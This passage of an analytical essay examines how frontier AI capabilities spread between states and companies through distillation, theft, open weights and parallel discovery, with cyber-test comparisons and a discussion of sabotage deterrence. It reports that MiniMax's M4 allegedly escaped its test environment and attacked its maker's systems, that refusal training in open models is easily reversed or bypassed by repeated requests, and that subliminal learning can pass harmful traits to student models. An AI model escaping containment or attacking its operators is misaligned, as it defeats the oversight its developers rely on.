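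A government can pay to recruit experts, as the Shanghai talent plan does. This is state-supported replication, and it is lawful as long as the recruits bring only their skills. Ding's case shows why American officials are still suspicious of such programmes. Paying people for their experience at Google gives them a reason to bring documents too, even if no official asks for any.

But hiring alone can't explain the strength of Chinese developers. Analysts at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China. A recruit also knows only part of how a model was made, and that knowledge goes out of date as methods change.

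### What the lack of a confirmed case tells us

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers succeeded in taking either company's models.

How reassuring this is depends on how often such a theft would become public. Let P be the probability, before considering the silence, that a state has stolen frontier weights. Let s be the chance that such a theft would have stayed out of public view until now. If we ignore false confirmations, the probability after considering the silence is

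P × s / (P × s + 1 − P)

Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that a model has been stolen, but suppose it is 20% before considering whether any theft has come to light. If 80% of thefts would stay hidden, the absence of a known theft lowers the probability only to about 17%. If 30% would stay hidden, the probability falls to about 7%.

There are good reasons to think s is high. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation, as OpenAI did in 2023, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet to protect its sources. Some rules require disclosure, but not always to the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, has companies report stolen weights to a regulator. Cases can also take a long time to become public. The intrusion at OpenAI took more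 than a year, and Ding was indicted almost two years after his first uploads. The lack of a public case is therefore stronger evidence about 2023 than about 2026.

Other evidence makes some kinds of theft less likely. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their main models, so an American developer could compare those files with its own. It would easily recognise a lightly modified copy and have good reason to announce it, but no developer has done so. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of collecting over 151 million exchanges with Claude, which a company that already held Claude's weights would hardly need to do. The cyber test results are further evidence, because a company running a stolen American model should not trail the frontier by months on them.

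These signs apply to companies that release models and compete for customers. An intelligence agency could run a stolen model on a few servers without giving it to any company, and none of the signs would appear.

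## How a demonstrated capability becomes a blueprint for others

Brenta can learn from Osprey without stealing files or opening false accounts. Its managers can learn from the launch announcement alone that the goal is achievable. Its engineers can study Calder's papers for hints about the method and collect Osprey's answers from websites where customers have posted them. If Calder or an imitator publishes a model's weights, Brenta can start from those. A leading model is a template in all these ways, but some save a follower much more work than others.

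Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for separating the effect of knowing that a capability exists from the effect of having the model's answers to copy. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, so rivals knew about it but had almost none of its answers. AISI, the British testing institute, also gave Mythos Preview and several later models the same test.

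### Four ways to learn from a leading model

An announcement can change what a follower decides to fund. Suppose a similar skill would cost Brenta $200 million to develop and earn it $1 billion if the project worked. If Brenta's managers put the chance of success at 10%, the expected return is $100 million and they should drop the project. If Osprey's launch raises their estimate to 50%, the expected return is $500 million and the project looks attractive, although they have learned nothing about how to do it. Their new estimate may be too optimistic, because Calder's success only shows that a company with Calder's chips and engineers could do it.

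Published details reduce the number of failed experiments an imitator has to run. If Brenta has ten candidate methods, only one of which works, and tries them in random order, it will need (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 attempts on average. If a paper rules out seven of the failures, the average drops to (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

These details often come from people other than the developer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Any rival who read this had reason to pay for longer attempts. Benchmarks also help rivals. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has models develop attacks on 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and scores how far they get. A developer can use it to measure progress, and its scored tasks provide most of what a training environment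 needs.

Chinese developers publish a lot of work that other Chinese developers can use. DeepSeek released its software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips shortly before MiniMax launched a model adapted to the same chips, according to *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* in the state-run Global Times. The article presents this as a trend but does not say that MiniMax used DeepSeek's code.

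A leading model's answers can become training data by accident as well as by design. DeepSeek's explanation for the OpenAI text in V3's training data, for example, was that it came from ordinary web pages. Anthropic largely prevented this with Mythos Preview by giving it to only a few dozen organisations. (The allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable concerns a later model that the public could use.)

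Published weights save a follower the most work. A team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro further on Huawei chips, according to Chinese media reports cited in Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). The team did not have to repeat DeepSeek's pretraining. If V4-Pro contains skills that DeepSeek distilled from an American model, the new version has them too, and no American provider has any record of the team.

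| What a follower learns from | What it saves | What it needs | Available from Mythos Preview in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announcement | Doubt about whether the goal is reachable | The news | Yes |
| Published details | Failed experiments | Papers, test reports, benchmarks | In part |
| The model's answers | Writing and checking training data | An account, a reseller or scraped text | Barely |
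| Published weights | Most of the training | A download and enough chips | No |

### What followed Mythos Preview

AISI's main test for long attacks is the simulated 32-step break-in described earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI reported on 30 April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. On the hardest of AISI's separate tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

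In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, set in an industrial control system, that no model had solved before. A follower trying to match the April version would have had an outdated target within weeks, even though Anthropic hadn't released a new model.

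| Model | Attempts that finished the 32-step attack | Average steps completed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | April 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not stated | April and May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | None reported | 11 | July 2026 |
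| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1 of 10 | 17 | July 2026 |
| Most capable American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | July 2026 |

Chinese claims to have matched Mythos began in June. Mallett's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) said that with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, China had "finally caught up" on cybersecurity. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had found the model as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

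But finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 was much weaker at the rest. In the simulated break-in, it completed half as many steps on average as the first version of Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 could do useful research on flaws but did not turn it into a working attack.

Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Anthropic later accused Z.ai of collecting reasoning from Opus 4.8 over 17 days in June and July, but at least some of the alleged collection came after GLM-5.2's release on 16 June.

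The other Chinese contender came from 360 Security Technology (Qihoo 360), one of the country's largest cybersecurity companies. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, a system for finding software flaws. Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". But according to Resilience Media (2026), he also said the company had not tried to replicate Mythos directly. Tulongfeng instead divides the work among several AI models and draws on the company's two decades of security experience.

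Zhou's own figures are modest. ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026) reports that Tulongfeng had identified 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%, though many of the others may not have been checked yet. Zhou put the remaining gap with American models at 20% to 30%, but without a public test that outsiders could repeat.

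Companies outside China made such claims too. *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that Tokyo's Sakana AI launched Fugu, a model it said matched Mythos and Fable 5. The launch came two weeks after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Sakana suddenly had customers who could not buy the American models, which gave it a good reason to compare Fugu with them.

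### Has China produced an equivalent?

In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model in the class of Fable 5 would arrive "Probably Q1". Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* later described this as a forecast that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. That is a fair reading, though Tang didn't mention Mythos or give a date.

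As of early December 2026, no independent test shows that a Chinese developer has done it, and the best evidence from the summer suggests that none had. Kimi K3 did finish the 32-step attack once, but it averaged 17 steps, which put it next to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and well behind the first Mythos Preview. The average is a better guide than the number of completed attacks, because one success in ten and three in ten are too close to separate two models.

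Later models may have come closer to Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as equal in cyber skills to the closed models of spring 2026. Mythos Preview came out that spring, but so did weaker models, so the rating doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 came to it.

MiniMax made the boldest claims when it launched M4 on 3 December. The company says that during development the model broke several modern encryption schemes that had no published attacks, and found many serious flaws in widely used software. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), the company says M4 then combined some of these flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. Similar skills made Mythos Preview alarming. The claims are also good publicity for a company that had been falling behind its rivals, and its shares rose by as much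 as 48% the day after the launch.

MiniMax admits that M4 lags well behind the best models outside China, but those models have improved since April. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and said it was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). M4 could therefore match April's Mythos Preview and still be far behind the leading models of December. Tang's forecast may already be true, but outsiders will need to test M4 to find out.

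The public might never see a Chinese Mythos. In one of ChinaTalk's three scenarios for such a model, the government keeps it inside companies and ministries, and the public hears only rumours.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Chinese developers and makers of open models could reach Mythos's level within six to twelve months, according to SecurityWeek. That would be between October 2026 and April 2027, counting from the April announcement.

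### Blueprint or parallel discovery?

Several companies may be working on the same problem with similar tools, so a rival that finishes second may not have copied anything.

GPT-5.5 is the strongest evidence for this explanation. AISI published its result for GPT-5.5 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and testing took some of that time. OpenAI could not have pretrained a frontier model in the rest. It had time for a short round of fine-tuning, but it had no supply of Mythos Preview's answers to train on. Even if OpenAI's staff had heard rumours in March, most of the work on GPT-5.5 must have been done before then.

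The longer trend would also lead us to expect a close finish. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February the institute calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a company one month behind the leader would have a model that handles tasks 2^(−1/4.7), or about 86%, as long as the leader's. Testers could easily miss such a small difference. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, so the trend cannot explain the size of the jump. But imitation does not easily explain why two companies made the same jump in one month.

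Mythos Preview may still have had skills that GPT-5.5 lacked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two models are similar on most cyber tasks but that Mythos is better at finding and exploiting new flaws, the skill it identifies as Anthropic's real claim to novelty. It cites ExploitBench and tests by the security company XBOW, which both show a significant gap. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi also sees a substantial gap and thinks Mythos is better at combining its skills in a large project.

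The simulated break-in was run too few times to show whether one model is better. In the May results, the newer Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. If the models were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5 is therefore good evidence that OpenAI reached most of the same skills by itself, but weaker evidence about the rarest skill.

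The phrase "by itself" also needs some qualification, because engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic read the same papers, use similar chips and sometimes move from one company to the other. The two companies had been each other's templates for years before April.

The Chinese evidence is mixed. 360 was using AI to find flaws before Anthropic's announcement could have influenced it, and by April it was describing AI as "the core engine of vulnerability discovery", according to Insurance Journal (2026). This suggests parallel work rather than copying, although some of the company's claims look doubtful. SecurityWeek reports that 360 took credit for finding a Windows flaw that Microsoft attributes to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich, who studied the company's announcements, thought its system did not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. He compared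 it to Big Sleep, a Google system that speeds up separate stages of the work.

If Mythos Preview had given Chinese developers a usable method, their models should have narrowed the gap with it unusually fast. Tests of GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July show no such jump, though two or three months may be too soon to expect one. M4 arrived after almost eight months, which was long enough for either imitation or independent work.

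OpenAI's first reasoning model is a better example of a method spreading. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that results improved as the model spent longer thinking. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which works on the same principle. But DeepSeek had already published, in February 2024, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1, so OpenAI's announcement probably showed DeepSeek which of its existing methods was worth more computing power.

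Mythos Preview has most clearly influenced goals and budgets. Zhou called it a "cyber nuclear weapon" and used it to argue that China needed its own, and South Korea's science minister cited it to justify new spending. Both could make these arguments without knowing how Anthropic had built the model.

### The Soviet bomb and the Smyth Report

The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without that help. They had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but they built the American one first because they knew it worked.

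The theft therefore saved perhaps two or three years. It could not provide uranium, which the Soviet programme was very short of at the start. A company that has stolen training code but lacks chips is in a similar position.

The United States also published a good deal voluntarily. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report described the methods that had produced uranium-235 and plutonium but left out the design of the bomb. Soviet publishers printed a translation for scientists and engineers. Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible. Readers of the report could also learn which of several expensive routes were worth taking, just as Brenta might from one of Calder's papers.

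The analogy with the atomic bomb fails in several places. Every bomb built from a design needs new plutonium, but a model's weights can be copied endlessly and the chips that run them can be reused. Competitors can also query a commercial model and train their own models on its answers, whereas Soviet scientists had no comparable access to an American bomb. A copy of the 1945 bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, while a copy of a frontier model falls behind newer models within months. Finally, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect a secret model.

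### What happens to safeguards in a copy

Copies made by distillation or theft often lack the original's filters and refusals, for the reasons given earlier.

Publishing the weights creates the same problem for a model's own developer. AISI points out that after release, a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When the institute tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after the request was repeated a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Mallett that an attacker can run such a model with "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

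MiniMax reduced some cyber skills in the public version of M4 and will offer a separate edition only to security researchers who meet its conditions. It hopes to publish the public version's weights after safety reviews. Removing a skill should protect better than training a model to refuse, but only if the skill is really gone. If MiniMax trained M4 not to use the skill, a modest amount of further training might bring it back.

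A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained a student, a second copy of the original model, on them. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

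The researchers then repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made harmful. Although they removed numbers with obvious bad associations, such as 666, the student still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which students of a normal teacher hardly ever did.

A simplified version of their mathematics shows why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and the teacher's new trait comes from a small change t to those weights. For small changes, the effect on the model's outputs is about Jt, where J is a table of numbers that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

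s = η Jᵀ J t

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we can multiply the two changes together:

t · s = η ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. J describes how the shared starting weights behave. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

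The experiments support this, since the trait mostly failed to pass between models with different origins, such as one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to acquire hidden traits this way, although it can easily pick up visible ones, as K3 may have done when it called itself Claude. The risk is greater among descendants of one open-weight model. If one team alters Qwen and publishes text written by the altered version, another team that trains its own copy of Qwen on that text could acquire a trait that neither team's filters would catch.

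### Copies in the hands of other states

States without the ability to build a strong model can download one. In 2026 Iran and China both ran influence campaigns with Chinese open-weight models, according to US officials and security researchers quoted in The Indian Express. The operators used the models to create agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks without help. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. In most cases, the officials said, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this.

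The Iranian campaign targeted Americans. Its accounts posed as ordinary people in large US cities, posted memes against the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the first half of the year.

The officials and researchers described the Iranian and Chinese campaigns as state-backed. They traced two similar campaigns to private companies in Israel, one of them the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye. A co-founder of IntelEye said its work was an experiment to test the safety of AI models and that the company does not run influence campaigns.

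The sources are mostly anonymous, and the newspaper does not say which models the operators used or how investigators linked the Iranian and Chinese accounts to governments. Follower counts are also weak evidence of whether the posts changed anyone's mind. But the story is plausible, because nothing in it requires a frontier model. Models that have been free to download for years can easily write short political posts. The new development was agents' ability to open and run the accounts with very little human work.

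Iran did not need to distil or steal an American model, and it has not publicly shown a comparable system of its own. If the Chinese developer got some of its model's skills from Claude or GPT, Iran benefited from them indirectly, but no public evidence shows whether that happened. The developer may not have known who was using its model.

### The case for open release

People who favour publishing weights argue that defenders need strong models as much as attackers do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and in late June its successor, Mythos 5, went to only about 100 businesses and federal agencies. A hospital in Brazil or a small software company in Poland was on neither list, but it could download GLM-5.2, which Graphistry called the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the frontier.

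The argument for giving defenders early access is strongest if the same skills will soon spread anyway. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos, expects that these skills "won't stay rare, or stay in careful hands". The programme's partners found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. If attackers will have comparable models within a year, defenders who can use one sooner have more time to make repairs.

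But the timing matters. AISI sees the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as a chance for defenders to prepare. Publishing a very capable model early gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day, and attackers may be quicker to use it, because defenders have to test a repair and install it everywhere. A developer also can't take the weights back if publishing them turns out to be a mistake. The better policy probably depends on what the model can do. Holding back a model achieves little when its abilities are already common, but publishing the first one that can reliably break into networks is much riskier.

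Open weights also let outsiders examine a model without its maker's permission. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights, and the test described earlier for traces of Fable's answers in K3 needs them too. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the answers the developer lets them see.

The last argument is that running a model on its own computers makes an organisation less dependent on the developer. It sends the developer no data, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off. This mattered in practice in June, when an order from Washington against foreign access led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. Users of GLM-5.2 faced no such risk. However, most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and in July Reuters reported that regulators in Beijing were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones. A country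 that relies on these models can keep every version it has downloaded, but China could decide not to publish the next one.

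## Why the leading model becomes a strategic target

Suppose Osprey can break into well-defended networks and no model in Brenta's country comes close. The government there can buy access to Osprey, copy or steal the model, sabotage the project behind it, or bargain for limits on what Calder builds next. A wider gap makes all of these options more valuable but some of them harder.

### Five options for a state that is behind

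Buying access is the cheapest and least provocative option. Allies of the leading country can offer something in return, such as public data, energy or preferential treatment for the company, but Chatham House warns that such a bargain does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. A rival state would also reveal to a foreign company which networks interest its analysts, because every request it sends goes through Calder's computers. As the gap grows, Calder's government also has more reason to stop the sale.

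Distillation can get around a ban on sales for a while, and a rival can learn more from a much stronger model. But it only works on models that outsiders can query. Rosen and Covino note that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. A rival that relies on distillation can't learn from these models while they remain internal, and they are probably the ones it fears most.

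States can steal models even before they are released. In RAND's framework, a routine operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million, which looks cheaper the further ahead the target model is.

Sabotage slows the leader down without giving the rival any new capability. An attacker might corrupt a training run, damage chips or cut the power to a data centre. A state that expects to catch up soon has little reason to take the risk of such an attack, but the risk looks more acceptable to a state that expects to fall further behind and fears what the leader will do with its advantage.

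Limits on development suit the country that is behind, so the leader needs its own reason to accept them. It might fear an accident, the spread of hacking tools to criminals, or sabotage. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China said they would reopen official talks on AI safety after a break of about two years. Either government can still pursue the other options during the talks.

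### What a lead of a few months is worth

Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months. If a rival is L months behind and that rate holds, then

lead in doublings = L/4

leader's performance ÷ rival's performance = 2^(L/4)

The British cyber tests described earlier mostly found lags of four to seven months, which correspond to leads of 1 to 1.75 doublings. AISI's trend estimates measure performance by task length, so the leader's model would handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as the rival's could. If the leader's model could handle 20-hour tasks, the rival's could handle tasks of six to ten hours.

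Suppose Brenta's country steals Osprey's weights when its own best model is seven months behind. The table shows each model's level in doublings above or below Osprey.

| Months after the theft | Calder's newest model | Stolen copy of Osprey | Rival's own newest model | Rival's gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
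| 7 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 1.25 | None |

The theft wipes out Calder's lead on the first day, but Calder keeps improving while the stolen file stays the same. After seven months, the rival's own model is as good as the stolen one. The rival's total gain over the whole period is L²/8, where L is the lag in months. That is 2 for a four-month lag and about 6 for a seven-month lag, so theft becomes about three times as valuable even though the lag is less than twice as long.

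The benefit lasts longer if the thief can build successors. Suppose the rival also has Calder's training code and enough chips to use it. Because the code is unfamiliar, the stolen line of models doubles its performance only every six months. The rival's own line still doubles every four months, so after t months it has gained t/4 − t/6 = t/12 doublings on the stolen line. It therefore takes 21 months to overtake the stolen line, instead of seven. A rival that could improve Osprey as fast as Calder does would stay level with Calder indefinitely.

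Sabotage has a more lasting effect in this model than stealing only the weights. If an attack sets Calder back three months, the rival's lag shrinks from seven months to four and stays there. This assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on copying Calder.

These figures depend on the doubling time, which is uncertain. If it is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks, the same lags amount to leads of only 0.9 to 1.5 doublings. Rosen and Covino put China seven to eight months behind, which is up to two doublings at their own rate. Unreleased models could make the true lead larger.

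The calculation also leaves out how many copies of its model each side can run and how the leading country uses its lead. That country could spend the seven months repairing its own software, which makes it safer when the rival catches up, or breaking into foreign networks, where it may keep its access long after its lead has gone. Even a small lead can be decisive if it lets a country complete an attack that would otherwise fail.

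The most important assumption is that the lag stays constant. If Osprey can do much of Calder's research, Calder will improve faster and the gap will widen, perhaps until the rival can no longer close it. A rival that expects this has a reason to act early.

### How governments have treated Mythos

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the best-documented government user of a frontier model. In April 2026, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Neither the agency nor the department had commented, according to TechRadar's *US security agency still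 using Mythos despite ban*.

The Financial Times later reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency was using the model "for offensive cyber operations". One person close to the arrangement said the model would help break into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would not confirm or deny the report, and TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says it is still unclear whether Mythos has been used in live operations.

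The evidence that the NSA used Mythos is fairly good, because two news organisations reported it and an American official has since described joint tests with intelligence agencies. Offensive use would fit the agency's job, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources in a single report. The agency was willing to use a supplier that its own department had blacklisted, which suggests that it valued the model highly.

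In June the NSA lost some of that access after the White House restricted Anthropic's newest models. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that the loss affected parts of the agency. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cited a broader New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos.

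The claim that Mythos broke into the NSA's systems is much weaker, because it passed through several people. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The Economist repeated the claim, and Tom's Hardware then described the systems as belonging to the NSA, although Warner had said only "our classified systems".

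An unnamed official gave a narrower account in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) says this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation tests its own defences, and that nobody claims an outsider got in.

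The narrower account is more believable because it is specific about what the model did and did not do. But it comes from one anonymous person, who may have wanted to play down an embarrassing result. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models, so the dramatic version suited him. The public doesn't know how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start, so the exercise could have been very hard or fairly easy.

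More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the Trump administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the models' abilities, since they wanted Washington to lift its restrictions, but many of them regularly use competing models for security audits and so had some basis for comparison.

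On 22 June, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expect frontier models to transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Named officials signed the statement, so it is strong evidence of the governments' public position. But they named no model, gave no test results and did not discuss the theft or sabotage of AI systems.

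A Reuters report, carried as CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, said the statement was light on details and mostly repeated standard advice. It also said that at around the same time, CISA cited AI threats in cutting the deadline for federal officials to deal with serious network flaws to three days. The shorter deadline is stronger evidence of concern than the statement, because a government is unlikely to impose that much work on itself just to make a point.

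Other governments have tried to get access. Chatham House reports that the EU said Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos after talks, and that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's own restricted model. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos through AISI. Anthropic later said it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, TechSpot reports.

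The EU's statement is good evidence because it is on the record, while the claim about British intelligence is second-hand. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s New A.I. Model Sets Off Global Alarms* calls Mythos a "geopolitical chip" and describes emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies. It adds little, though, because it is a one-paragraph digest of another outlet's report. Most of this interest is defensive. A central bank, for example, has good reason to want Mythos to find the holes in its own software.

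### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

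According to the argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that alone controlled superintelligence might dominate every other state, or it might lose control of the system and destroy everyone. Rivals could accept neither outcome, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from seeking a monopoly and should hold back. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping the dangerous project beforehand.

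Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps. A rival might begin with covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and wider hostilities. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to communicate and observe each other better, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

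Governments can't act on a threat like this unless they can see what their rivals are building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often can't see this. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't detect a better algorithm this way. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

Later models support this objection. An agency that judged progress by computing power alone would have badly underrated Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch AI's estimates matched Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the computing power. The problem is probably smaller for superintelligence if building it takes far more chips than building other models, but nobody knows whether it will.

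Even with good information, governments would have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible to rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this leaves enough time to act. It points out that AI already speeds up researchers' work a little more with each new model, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

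Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer earlier limits that outsiders can check more easily, such as restrictions on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These would address the visibility problem well, but they would also restrict a great deal of ordinary AI work.

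MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

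The high stakes make delay a poor deterrent. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 units and expects to lose 15 units to the project and any punishment. It will continue as long as its chance of winning is above 15%, so sabotage that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% won't make it quit. If winning is worth 200 units, sabotage has to push the chance below 7.5% to make it quit.

But sabotage can still be attractive to a rival. In the lead-time example, a seven-month delay would let the follower catch up completely. MIRI's argument gives good reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep a determined government from starting a project, but a rival might still attack once the project was under way.

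The stakes also make a rival quicker to attack. A frightened government would attack if

q × (loss if the rival wins) > cost of attacking

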